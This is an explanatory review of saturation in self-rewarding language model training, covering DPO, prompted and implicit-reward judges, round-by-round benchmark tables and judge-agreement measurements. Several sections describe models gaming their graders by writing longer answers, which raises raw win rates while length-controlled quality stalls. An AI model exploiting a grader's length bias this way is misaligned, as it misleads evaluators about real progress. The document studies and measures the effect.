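# Saturation in self-rewarding language model training: causes and remedies

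## The training loop and what saturation means

Self-rewarding training improves a language model with preference data that the model produces itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and then trains to prefer its best-graded answer over its worst. One pass through these steps is a round. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to human comparisons of answers and then freezes it, so the human data limit what later training can achieve. Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the self-rewarding loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). They hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at grading, because grading is itself an instruction to follow. Their model improved in the rounds they ran, but in later experiments the gains often shrank within a few rounds and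 sometimes reversed.

### One prompt through one round

Yuan and colleagues start with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate, frozen chat model then generates new prompts by imitating human ones, such as "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" The model in training samples four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the four differ.

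The same model then grades each answer, following a prompt with an additive rubric. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering the basics usefully, a fourth for being clear, well organized and written as an assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert content with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total. Because the total varies between attempts, Yuan and colleagues have the model grade every answer three times and average the totals.

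Suppose the four averages are 4.33, 4.00, 3.33 and 2.67. The answer with 4.33 becomes the chosen answer, the one with 2.67 becomes the rejected answer, and the other two are not used. If all four averaged 4.00, they would tie and the prompt would yield no training pair.

Tied scores can leave the loop with few preference pairs to train on. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model sometimes ignored the scoring format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. They got 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 from the same number of prompts with the grading examples.

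### What the training step optimizes

The pairs now go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed so that a model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The method gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ an implicit reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

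Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The term $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model at the start of the round. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and it is 0.1 in the self-rewarding experiments discussed here. The implicit reward is positive when the answer is more likely under the trained model than under the reference, and negative when it is less likely.

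Training minimizes a loss that compares the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The loss is an average over the $|D|$ pairs in the set $D$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the rejected one.

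Why should a ratio of probabilities count as a reward? Rafailov and colleagues start from the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize the average reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference. The best model under that objective, written $p^{*}$, has a known form:

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

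$Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,[\log p^{*}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]+\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible, but it isn't needed to compare two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term is the same in both rewards, so it cancels.

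At the start of the round, the model is identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on the pair is about 0.69. If training makes the better stain-removal answer a hundred times more likely and the worse one a hundred times less likely, the implicit rewards become +0.46 and −0.46, and the loss drops to about 0.34. Spread over an answer of 300 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), a factor of a hundred is a change of only about 1.5 percent per token.

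The judge's scores determine which answer in a pair is chosen and which is rejected, but the DPO loss does not include the size of the score gap between them. A pair graded 4.33 and 2.67 therefore trains the model in the same way as a pair graded 4.33 and 4.00, even though a gap of 0.33 can come from one extra point in one of three gradings.

### Two ways for a model to judge itself

The judge in this example is a prompted judge, meaning the language model is asked to score an answer or to say which of two is better. Its quality depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Before it was trained on any grading examples, the model of Yuan and colleagues ordered pairs of answers the same way as human raters 65.1 percent of the time with the additive rubric, but only 26.6 percent of the time with a multiple-choice rubric from earlier work.

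The implicit reward can serve as a judge without a written judging prompt. With the current model and a reference model, one can compute the ratio for each new answer and rank answers by it. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with five answers per prompt, leaving out $\beta$ and $Z(x)$ because neither changes the order of answers to the same prompt. Its reference is the model before supervised fine-tuning, so in the first round the ranking favors answers that fine-tuning made more likely.

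They use it because their models are small. Models of around 7 billion parameters mostly lack the instruction-following and reasoning needed to grade by rubric. With a prompted judge, their Llama 3 model's average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tests fell in the first round, while with the implicit reward it rose slightly. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results from the implicit reward on Mistral-7B, another small open model. The prompted judge there was right on only about half of a set of test pairs, no better than chance.

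The implicit reward also has weaknesses. DPO trains it to agree with the previous round's labels, so on those pairs it mostly reproduces the labels, including the mistakes. Whole-number rubric scores often tie, and the loop then discards the pair. Two log-ratios are almost never equal, so with the implicit reward every prompt yields a pair, even when the answers are equally good. The two kinds of judge also often disagree. In the models that Zhou and colleagues trained, the consistency rate between them, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two judges rank the same answers, was near one half.

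### The benchmarks

In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 typical user instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The raw win rate is the average probability that this grader prefers the tested model's answer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for graders' preference for long answers. It fits a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. In a test that prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate rose from 22.9 percent when concise to 64.3 percent when detailed, while its length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

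Arena-Hard also counts wins, against an older GPT-4 and on harder prompts from real users. In MT-Bench, a model answers 80 multi-turn questions and a grader scores its replies out of 10. RewardBench tests judges instead of writers, measuring how often a judge picks the answer known to be the better of a pair.

Papers use different graders. For AlpacaEval, for example, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, while Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo. Win rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, and only the change from round to round within a paper is safe to interpret. *CREAM* reports accuracy on tests with fixed right answers, where length alone doesn't raise an answer's score.

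### Counting rounds

The papers number their models differently, and "M3" can mean two rounds of training or three. On a common scale, with supervised fine-tuning left out of the count, the labels line up like this:

| Paper | Supervised model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | M1 | M2 | M3 | | | |
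| Wang and colleagues, *CREAM* | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | | |
| Wang and colleagues, *Temporal Self-Rewarding* | SFT | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | |

The last row applies to plain self-rewarding, the unmodified loop in which the current model generates and labels both answers in a pair. Wang and colleagues ran their modified method for only two rounds because each round trains an extra temporary model and so takes about twice as much compute.

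Yuan and colleagues count three iterations in the founding study, but the first is the supervised model, so their evidence covers only two rounds of self-rewarding training, on one model and in one setting. That is too few to show a plateau, though they expected one and wrote that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios".

The amount of training in a round also varies. Yuan and colleagues used nearly twice as many pairs in their second round as in their first, whereas Zhou and colleagues drew 4,000 prompts for every round. A gain that stays steady from one round to the next may partly reflect more data in the later round.

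### Flattening, decline and longer answers

Saturation in the strict sense means that each round adds less than the one before, until the gain is close to zero. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, under plain self-rewarding. The model's length-controlled win rate rose by 8.4 points in the first round and by a total of 1.7 points over the next three.

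Decline means that performance falls below that of an earlier round. In *CREAM*, Llama 3 reached its best average accuracy after one round of plain self-rewarding, but after five rounds it was nearly 12 points below the supervised model it had started from. If the loop had only run out of things to learn, accuracy would have leveled off. The later rounds made the model worse, so an explanation for a plateau does not necessarily explain a decline.

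Longer answers can hide a plateau or a decline in quality. Zhou and colleagues put Mistral-7B-Instruct through three rounds of plain self-rewarding, and its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose every round, from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, while its average answer grew 85 percent longer. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 26.7 percent after the first round and ended at 24.0. On 805 instructions, a win rate in this range has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so the drop alone is only weak evidence of a decline. A cautious interpretation is that quality at equal length stopped improving after the first round while the raw win rate kept rising.

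The same doubt applies to the original experiment. The average answer more than doubled in length over two rounds, from 1,092 to 2,552, while the raw win rate also doubled. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might be a factor, but the length-controlled win rate did not yet exist. They also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and their judgments agreed with the grader's. But length sways human readers too, so this check cannot show how much of the gain came from better content.

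### Three proposed causes

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues argue that because the chosen and rejected answers come from the same improving model, they grow so alike that DPO can learn almost nothing from the difference. *CREAM* attributes saturation to the judge: when two answers are similar in quality, the judge's errors outweigh the real difference between them, and the next round trains on the wrong labels. The remaining explanation is that the prompts have become too easy, so the model answers them well on every attempt and no pair contains both a good answer and a bad one.

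These explanations overlap, since easy prompts produce similar answers, and a judge's errors decide the label when answers are similar. But they imply different remedies. If judge error is the bottleneck, an accurate outside judge labeling the same answers should restore the gains. If the answers have become equal in quality, even a perfect judge has no basis for preferring one, and the loop needs different answers, either from another version of the model or from harder prompts.

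## Benchmark results round by round

In per-round scores from five papers, the gains from plain self-rewarding flattened by the third or fourth round for only some models, though flattening by then is often described as the general pattern. Qwen2.5-7B flattened, Llama 2 7B got worse from the first round on, and several other models were still improving when their runs ended. The change between rounds is also often smaller than the benchmark's error, so one flat or falling round is weak evidence of saturation.

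### Two rounds on Llama 2 70B

Performance did not level off in the original self-rewarding experiment. Yuan and colleagues measured a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 9.94 percent for their supervised model, 15.38 percent after one round and 20.44 percent after two, gains of 5.4 and 5.1 points. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.01 and then to 7.25. They also had GPT-4 compare successive models directly on 256 prompts. The second-round model won 47.7 percent of its comparisons with the first-round model, lost 12.5 percent and tied the rest.

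This run is short, and it is also a poor guide to what the loop does on its own. Most of the growth in answer length came in the second round, from 1,552 to 2,552 characters, so the second gain came with an even larger increase in length than the first. Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model to decide when to end each round. They saved the model every 200 training steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous saved version. This check would probably have ended a round early if further training had begun to do harm. The plain loops in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, *CREAM* and the work of Zhou and colleagues had no such check, and each round made a fixed number of passes over its pairs.

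The model won more comparisons in each of these two rounds, but its accuracy fell on several tests with fixed right answers. It fell from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, stayed at about 69.3. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts, which imitate ordinary requests to an assistant, have little to do with the skills in these tests.

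### Four rounds on five models

Wang and colleagues ran the plain loop for four rounds as the baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, and they did so on five models from three families. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, with the gain over the previous round in parentheses:

| Model | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
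| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93 (+0.94) | 2.74 (−1.19) | 2.57 (−0.17) | 3.37 (+0.80) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 13.29 (+4.56) | 17.00 (+3.71) | 17.54 (+0.54) | 19.92 (+2.38) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 (+9.46) | 33.51 (+4.09) | 33.14 (−0.37) | 35.57 (+2.43) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 (+8.37) | 21.66 (+1.84) | 20.24 (−1.42) | 21.53 (+1.29) |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 (+5.26) | 18.97 (+0.99) | 26.15 (+7.18) | 25.48 (−0.67) |

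Averaged over the five models, the gain was 5.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 1.2 in each of the last two. These averages fit the common summary quite well, but the third-round figure depends entirely on Mistral, which had its best round while the other four models gained nothing on average. The 8B and 70B Llama models each gained about 2.4 points in the fourth round after appearing to saturate in the third.

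Llama 3.2 3B is a different case because it had no gain that could shrink. It won about 3 percent of comparisons both before and after the loop.

On Arena-Hard, the 70B model kept improving. It scored 13.0 before the loop and 26.2, 29.2, 34.8 and 38.9 after successive rounds, so the last two rounds added almost 10 points. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, because Arena-Hard scores have no length correction and Wang and colleagues report no answer lengths for this model. Over the same two rounds, its raw AlpacaEval win rate also rose by 4.7 points, while its length-controlled win rate rose by 2.1.

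They also report Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tests outside the training domain, where it plateaus early. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0 to 54.6 percent in two rounds and reached 55.0 percent by the fourth. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 36 before the loop and 39 after both the second and fourth rounds.

### Longer answers as false progress

The clearest case of the raw win rate rising after the length-controlled rate had peaked is the Mistral-7B-Instruct run of Zhou and colleagues. From the first round to the third, the raw rate rose by 2.4 points and the length-controlled rate fell by 2.7, while average answer length grew by half. They call the rise in the raw rate a "false improvement". The Qwen model in *Temporal Self-Rewarding* had a milder version of the same problem, with the raw rate rising from 15.5 to 18.1 percent between the second and fourth rounds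 while the length-controlled rate stayed at about 21.6 percent.

These comparisons don't show whether length caused the rise in the raw rate or only accompanied it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly by varying how strongly one round of training favors short answers. Like other judges, the model's own judge prefers long answers, so choosing pairs by score alone teaches the model to write longer ones. Wu and colleagues therefore treat answers that score close to the best one as equally good and use the shortest as the chosen answer. They use the longest of the answers that score close to the worst one as the rejected answer. A parameter sets how close the scores must be in both cases, as a share of the distance between the best and worst scores.

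They then ran the fourth round of their self-rewarding baseline several times from the same third-round model, changing only this parameter. At zero, the plain selection rule, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points, the length-controlled rate fell by 0.2 and answers got longer. At 30 percent, the raw rate fell by 2.6 points, the length-controlled rate rose by 1.0 and answers got shorter. The raw rate differed by more than 4 points between the two settings, but the length-controlled rate differed by only about 1. A small change in length can therefore easily produce a raw gain of a point or two per round, which is what many late rounds show.

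### Four rounds with answer length under control

That baseline included the length rule in every round, so it is not fully plain. It is still informative because Wu and colleagues ran it for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger starting point than most. They averaged 11 of the model's own gradings for each answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues used three.

Their own method also uses the model as a meta-judge, which picks the better of two gradings the model gave the same answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer that grading. This judge training ran only in the first two rounds. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval and ordinary scores for Arena-Hard. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model.

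| Benchmark and method | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, self-rewarding with length rule | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding with length rule | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

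Wu and colleagues motivate their method by citing the "rapid saturation" of earlier self-rewarding training, but their baseline's gains on AlpacaEval grew for three rounds, from 1.5 points to 3.5 and then 4.5, before dropping to 0.6 in the fourth. The only other evidence of saturation in this baseline is a fall of 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, where the 95 percent intervals extend about 2 points either way.

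Meta-Rewarding gained 4.0 points on AlpacaEval in the fourth round and ended 4.0 points ahead of the baseline. On Arena-Hard it was slightly behind the baseline after round three and 1.8 points ahead after round four, with overlapping intervals. Meta-Rewarding probably extends the gains, but the evidence is stronger on AlpacaEval than on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard. The headline rise from 22.9 to 39.4 percent also includes 2.6 points from supervised fine-tuning on grading examples before the loop began.

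### Five rounds on Llama 3

In the longest of these runs, a baseline for *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with the plain loop for five rounds, using the implicit reward as the judge. Average accuracy on GSM8K and four question-answering sets, two of them from ARC, was 80.24 percent before the loop and 80.99, 80.71, 79.32, 75.55 and 68.59 percent after rounds one to five. It rose by 0.8 points in the first round, then fell by more each round, from 0.3 points in the second to 7.0 in the fifth.

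Every loss was larger than the one before it. GSM8K fell the most, from 78.4 to 59.3 percent, and more than half of that drop came in the fourth round. Irrelevant training prompts can't explain the decline, since most prompts came from the training portions of the same five tests.

Llama 2's scores started falling sooner. Over two rounds, the 7B model fell from 49.35 percent to 48.00 and then 40.08, and the 13B model fell from 55.41 to 54.88 and then 49.33. A version of Llama 3 8B without Meta's instruction training dipped from 34.52 to 33.62 and then recovered to 35.55. With a prompted judge in place of the implicit reward, the ordinary Llama 3 model fell to 77.62 in the first round and 77.17 in the second.

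A higher learning rate may help explain why accuracy collapsed in *CREAM* but held steady in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, which trained a model from nearly the same family. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and it was twice as high in *CREAM*. Zhou and colleagues also used the lower rate, and they give it as one reason their GSM8K and MMLU scores barely moved in three rounds. Yuan and colleagues started each round at the higher rate, and their model lost accuracy too. This is a conjecture, because the four papers also differ in their prompts and judges. If it is right, some of the decline comes from the training settings and not from self-judgment itself.

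Prompt reuse may also have contributed. *CREAM* describes about 21,000 prompts in total and reports about 9,600 training samples for each of the five rounds of its modified method. In later rounds, the model therefore probably trained on prompts it had already seen, and the baseline presumably did too.

### Late gains compared with benchmark error

If each AlpacaEval instruction were an independent win or loss, the difference between two win rates near 20 percent would have a standard error of about 2.0 points. The true standard error may be lower, because the grader outputs probabilities rather than wins or losses and both models answer the same instructions. It may also be higher, because training again with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model, and the score tables don't include the spread over repeated runs.

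Two accidental repeats suggest a margin of error of about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues list the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct model that starts the loop at 23.5 percent in one set of results and 22.1 in another. Wu and colleagues list an untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 22.9 percent but also measured it at 24.6, a difference they attribute to the prompt template. Both gaps arose without any self-rewarding training, and at about 1.5 points they are as large as many of the late-round gains.

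The same calculation gives a standard error of just under 1 point for the difference between two models on the *CREAM* average, which covers roughly 7,000 questions. The next table applies these estimates to the last two rounds of every run, where a plateau should be visible. Win rates are length-controlled except for Llama 2 70B.

| Run | Rounds | Change over last two rounds | Rough standard error | Result |
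|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Yuan and colleagues | 2 | +10.5 (raw win rate) | 1.8 | Rising, with much longer answers |
| Mistral 7B, Wang and colleagues, *Temporal* | 4 | +6.5 | 2.1 | Rising |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with length rule, Wu and colleagues | 4 | +5.1 | 2.3 | Rising |
| Mistral 7B, implicit reward, Zhou and colleagues | 3 | +3.7 | 1.6 | Rising |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *Temporal* | 4 | +2.9 | 1.9 | Unclear |
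| Llama 3.1 70B, *Temporal* | 4 | +2.1 | 2.4 | Unclear |
| Llama 3 8B without instruction training, Wang and colleagues, *CREAM* | 2 | +1.0 (accuracy) | 0.9 | Unclear |
| Llama 3.2 3B, *Temporal* | 4 | +0.6 | 0.9 | Flat throughout |
| Qwen2.5 7B, *Temporal* | 4 | −0.1 | 2.1 | Flat |
| Mistral 7B, prompted judge, Zhou and colleagues | 3 | −1.8 | 1.6 | Flat or falling |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Zhou and colleagues | 3 | −2.7 | 2.2 | Flat or falling |
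| Llama 2 13B, *CREAM* | 2 | −6.1 (accuracy) | 0.9 | Falling |
| Llama 2 7B, *CREAM* | 2 | −9.3 (accuracy) | 0.9 | Falling |
| Llama 3 8B, *CREAM* | 5 | −10.7 (accuracy) | 0.8 | Falling |

The three results for Mistral 7B differ. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, its length-controlled win rate doubled in four rounds. Zhou and colleagues saw it rise from 10.7 to 12.6 percent with a prompted judge, then fall back to 10.7 by the third round. In their runs with the implicit reward, it reached 14.2 percent. The training recipe evidently matters as much as the model, so these data cannot settle whether Mistral saturates.

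Only Qwen clearly fits the common description of large early gains followed by a plateau. The 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models may fit it too, but their late gains are also compatible with a slow, steady rise. Distinguishing a true gain of 1 point per round from no gain at two standard errors would take about 13,000 instructions instead of 805.

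## Measurements of the answers and the judge inside the loop

Benchmark scores show how good a model is after each round, but not why one round helped less than the one before. To explain that, researchers have measured how much the chosen and rejected answers in the training data differ and how reliably the judge tells them apart. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two answers grew closer in quality and content. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the model's judge agreed with a second judge about as often as a coin flip would. Each finding comes from a single paper and is a correlation, because the researchers tracked the loop without changing one factor to see its effect.

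### The shrinking score gap

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, Wang and colleagues measured the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers using the five-point additive rubric. Llama's own judge changes every round, so a fixed outside grader makes the rounds comparable. Over four rounds of plain self-rewarding, the average gap shrank by a factor of nine.

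The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate nevertheless rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round, compared with 4.6 in the first. If gains were proportional to the gap, the fourth round would have added only about half a point. Arena-Hard gains don't track the gap either, since the largest, 1.7 points, came in the third round. MT-Bench scores track it most closely, with successive changes of +0.52, +0.27, +0.14 and −0.08, but the benchmark has only 80 questions.

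A small gap between the chosen and rejected answers can still support learning because the DPO loss does not depend on the gap's size. If the chosen answer is better in slightly more than half of the pairs, thousands of pairs together move the model toward better answers.

The measured gap also depends on the judge that picked the pair. Suppose GPT-4o-mini scored seven answers to the stain-removal question 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. A judge that agreed with these scores would choose a 5 and reject a 3, for a gap of 2. If the judge picked at random, the gap would average zero over many prompts. A ninefold fall could therefore mean that the answers converged, that the judge got worse at picking them, or both. The spread of GPT-4o-mini's scores over all the sampled answers would separate these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues report the gap only for the selected pairs.

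### Similarity and the loss of diversity

Their second measurement supports convergence. They represented each answer by its last-layer features, the numbers a language model computes just before it predicts the next word, and took the cosine similarity of the chosen and rejected answers, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity rose quickly over the four rounds as the score gap fell. It depends less on the judge's accuracy than the score gap does, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change it.

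This measurement is less reliable if the features come from the model in training, because each round changes the features as well as the answers. Some of the rise could then come from the model representing all answers more alike. Taking the features from a fixed outside model would avoid this problem, as using GPT-4o-mini does for the scores.

Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to the loss of diversity in a model's writing that is a known side effect of reinforcement learning. They cite 2023 work by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues on how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects diversity. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low entropy as a characteristic of models trained this way, meaning they concentrate probability on fewer answers. This literature mostly concerns training against a separate reward model, so it makes convergence in the self-rewarding loop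 plausible but does not measure it.

The formula for the best model under the preference-training objective shows how repeated rounds could narrow the answers. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the next round starts from the result. If the reward stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, the model after $t$ rounds would be

$$p_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

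where $p_0$ is the model before the loop. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to it in one round and 55 times more likely in four. Real rounds fall well short of this, since they make only one or two passes over a few thousand pairs, but the direction is the same.

Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under this formula, so the model can lose variety in quality while keeping variety in wording. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues sampled 35,000 answers per round in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and typically removed no more than 50 exact duplicates. Their modified loop also trains the judge, but the count suggests that exact repetition is rare and that answers, if they converge, are more likely to become paraphrases than copies.

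### Agreement between judges

*CREAM* measures how similarly two successive versions of Llama 3 8B rank the same five answers, using the implicit reward as the judge. Five answers form ten pairs, and the consistency rate is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over prompts. It is a rescaled Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement:

$$C=\frac{\tau+1}{2},\qquad \tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

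Two unrelated rankings would give a consistency rate of 0.5 on average. They would agree on both the best and the worst answer in 1 case in 20.

Zhou and colleagues instead compare two judges within one model, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. They measure how often the two disagree on each round's newly generated pairs and on the pairs the model has just trained on. The table converts their disagreement rates to agreement rates.

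| Judges compared | Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and previous implicit reward, order of all pairs | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.46 | | 0.50 |
| Current and previous implicit reward, same best and worst answer | Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.12 | | 0.05 |
| Prompted judge and implicit reward, new pairs | Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
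| Prompted judge and implicit reward, pairs already trained on | Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The most surprising figure is 0.39, which is below chance because the two versions put more pairs in opposite orders than in the same order. Wang and colleagues themselves argue in *CREAM* that successive models should behave alike, since each trains on labels from the one before, so agreement should be above one half.

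Part of the answer may be how the method handles its first comparison. Before the first round, the previous model is also the reference, so its implicit reward is zero for every answer and can't rank them. *CREAM* ranks by the reference model's log-probability instead. The current model's implicit reward subtracts that same log-probability, which makes the two rankings less similar. The first-round training data in *CREAM* also average 0.39, with 46 percent of prompts below 0.4 and only 5 percent above 0.8. However, the published table labels its 0.39 as a comparison between the models before and after the first round, where the substitution shouldn't be needed. The substitution is therefore only a possible explanation, and it doesn't explain the 0.46 in the following round.

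Agreement on the best and worst answers matters more for training, because only those two enter the pair. After the second round, the judge and its previous version chose the same best and worst of five answers for 12 percent of prompts, which is above chance but still low.

Low agreement limits how accurate the judges can be. If one answer in a pair is better, exactly one judge is wrong whenever two judges disagree. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed $(1+C)/2$, which is about 70 percent for a consistency rate $C$ of 0.39 and 73 percent for 0.46. This fits the direct test in *CREAM*, where no self-rewarding method ranked more than about 70 percent of pairs correctly, either on RewardBench or on self-generated answers with known correct rankings.

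The limit holds only if one answer is better than the other. When two answers are equally good, the judges can disagree without either making a mistake. *CREAM* interprets low consistency partly as a sign that the pair is close to a tie. Disagreement between judges can therefore come from poor judging or from answers that have converged, and the consistency rate alone can't distinguish the two.

### How often the judge is right

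The near-50 percent agreement that Zhou and colleagues found may have been due to the judge guessing, since a judge that guesses will agree with any other judge half the time. They tested the prompted judge on four parts of RewardBench, covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy was about 50 percent for Mistral 7B and 60 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Before the loop, both models had trained on 2,000 grading examples with scores from Llama 3 70B. The accuracy figures exclude test pairs that the judge scored equally.

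On pairs already used for training, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels that the prompted judge gave one round earlier. The current prompted judge agrees with the implicit reward on about half of these pairs, which suggests that it often reverses the earlier labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that a judge that had improved would also reverse some old labels, but this is a weak defense of a judge with 50 percent accuracy.

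When the prompted judge and the implicit reward agreed on a test pair, they were right more often than either was alone, as one would expect if each had some information and they made different mistakes. But in plain self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these agreed labels gradually fell from round to round. Of these measurements, this is the closest to direct evidence that a judge gets worse during the loop.

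The main contrary evidence comes from the much larger Llama 2 70B. Yuan and colleagues prompted the model to judge answers and compared its judgments with held-out human rankings. The judge ordered 78.7 percent of pairs correctly before the loop, 80.4 percent after one round and 81.7 percent after two, although the loop added no new grading examples. Kendall's tau with the human rankings rose from 0.253 to 0.315 and then 0.324.

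The improvement is small for the size of the test. The test set has 541 examples, or about 190 prompts with an average of 2.85 ranked answers each. With the roughly 500 pairs this makes, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The data are good evidence that the 70B judge didn't collapse in two rounds, but weaker evidence that it improved.

Neither this test nor RewardBench uses the pairs that the loop trains on. The human rankings cover answers that people wrote, which can differ in obvious ways, while in later rounds of the loop the judge may have to distinguish between seven similar answers from one model. Because that task is harder, the judge can get worse at it even if its accuracy on the test set stays the same. To get closer to the real task, Wu and colleagues also tested their judges on answers from the model they started with, using a version of GPT-4 in place of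 human rankings.

### Ties and usable pairs

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the number of usable pairs did not fall steadily over the three rounds. Mistral 7B produced 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168. At the 4,000 prompts per round given in the main text, that averages about 91 percent of prompts for the first model and 77 percent for the second. (An appendix gives 5,000 prompts, which would lower the shares but not change the trend.) If the answers had converged and the judge had scored them as equal, more prompts would have ended in ties, leaving fewer pairs for training. Because the supply of pairs held up, a shortage can't explain why the win rates of these models stalled.

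A noisy judge also produces pairs, so the steady count does not prove that the answers still differed in quality. A judge that ignored the answer and gave a 4 with probability 0.6, a 3 with probability 0.2 and a 5 with probability 0.2 would give all four answers to a prompt the same score only 13 percent of the time. The other 87 percent of prompts would still yield a pair, with a random label. The real share of prompts that yielded a pair for Mistral 7B was close to this, and its judge was no better than chance on RewardBench.

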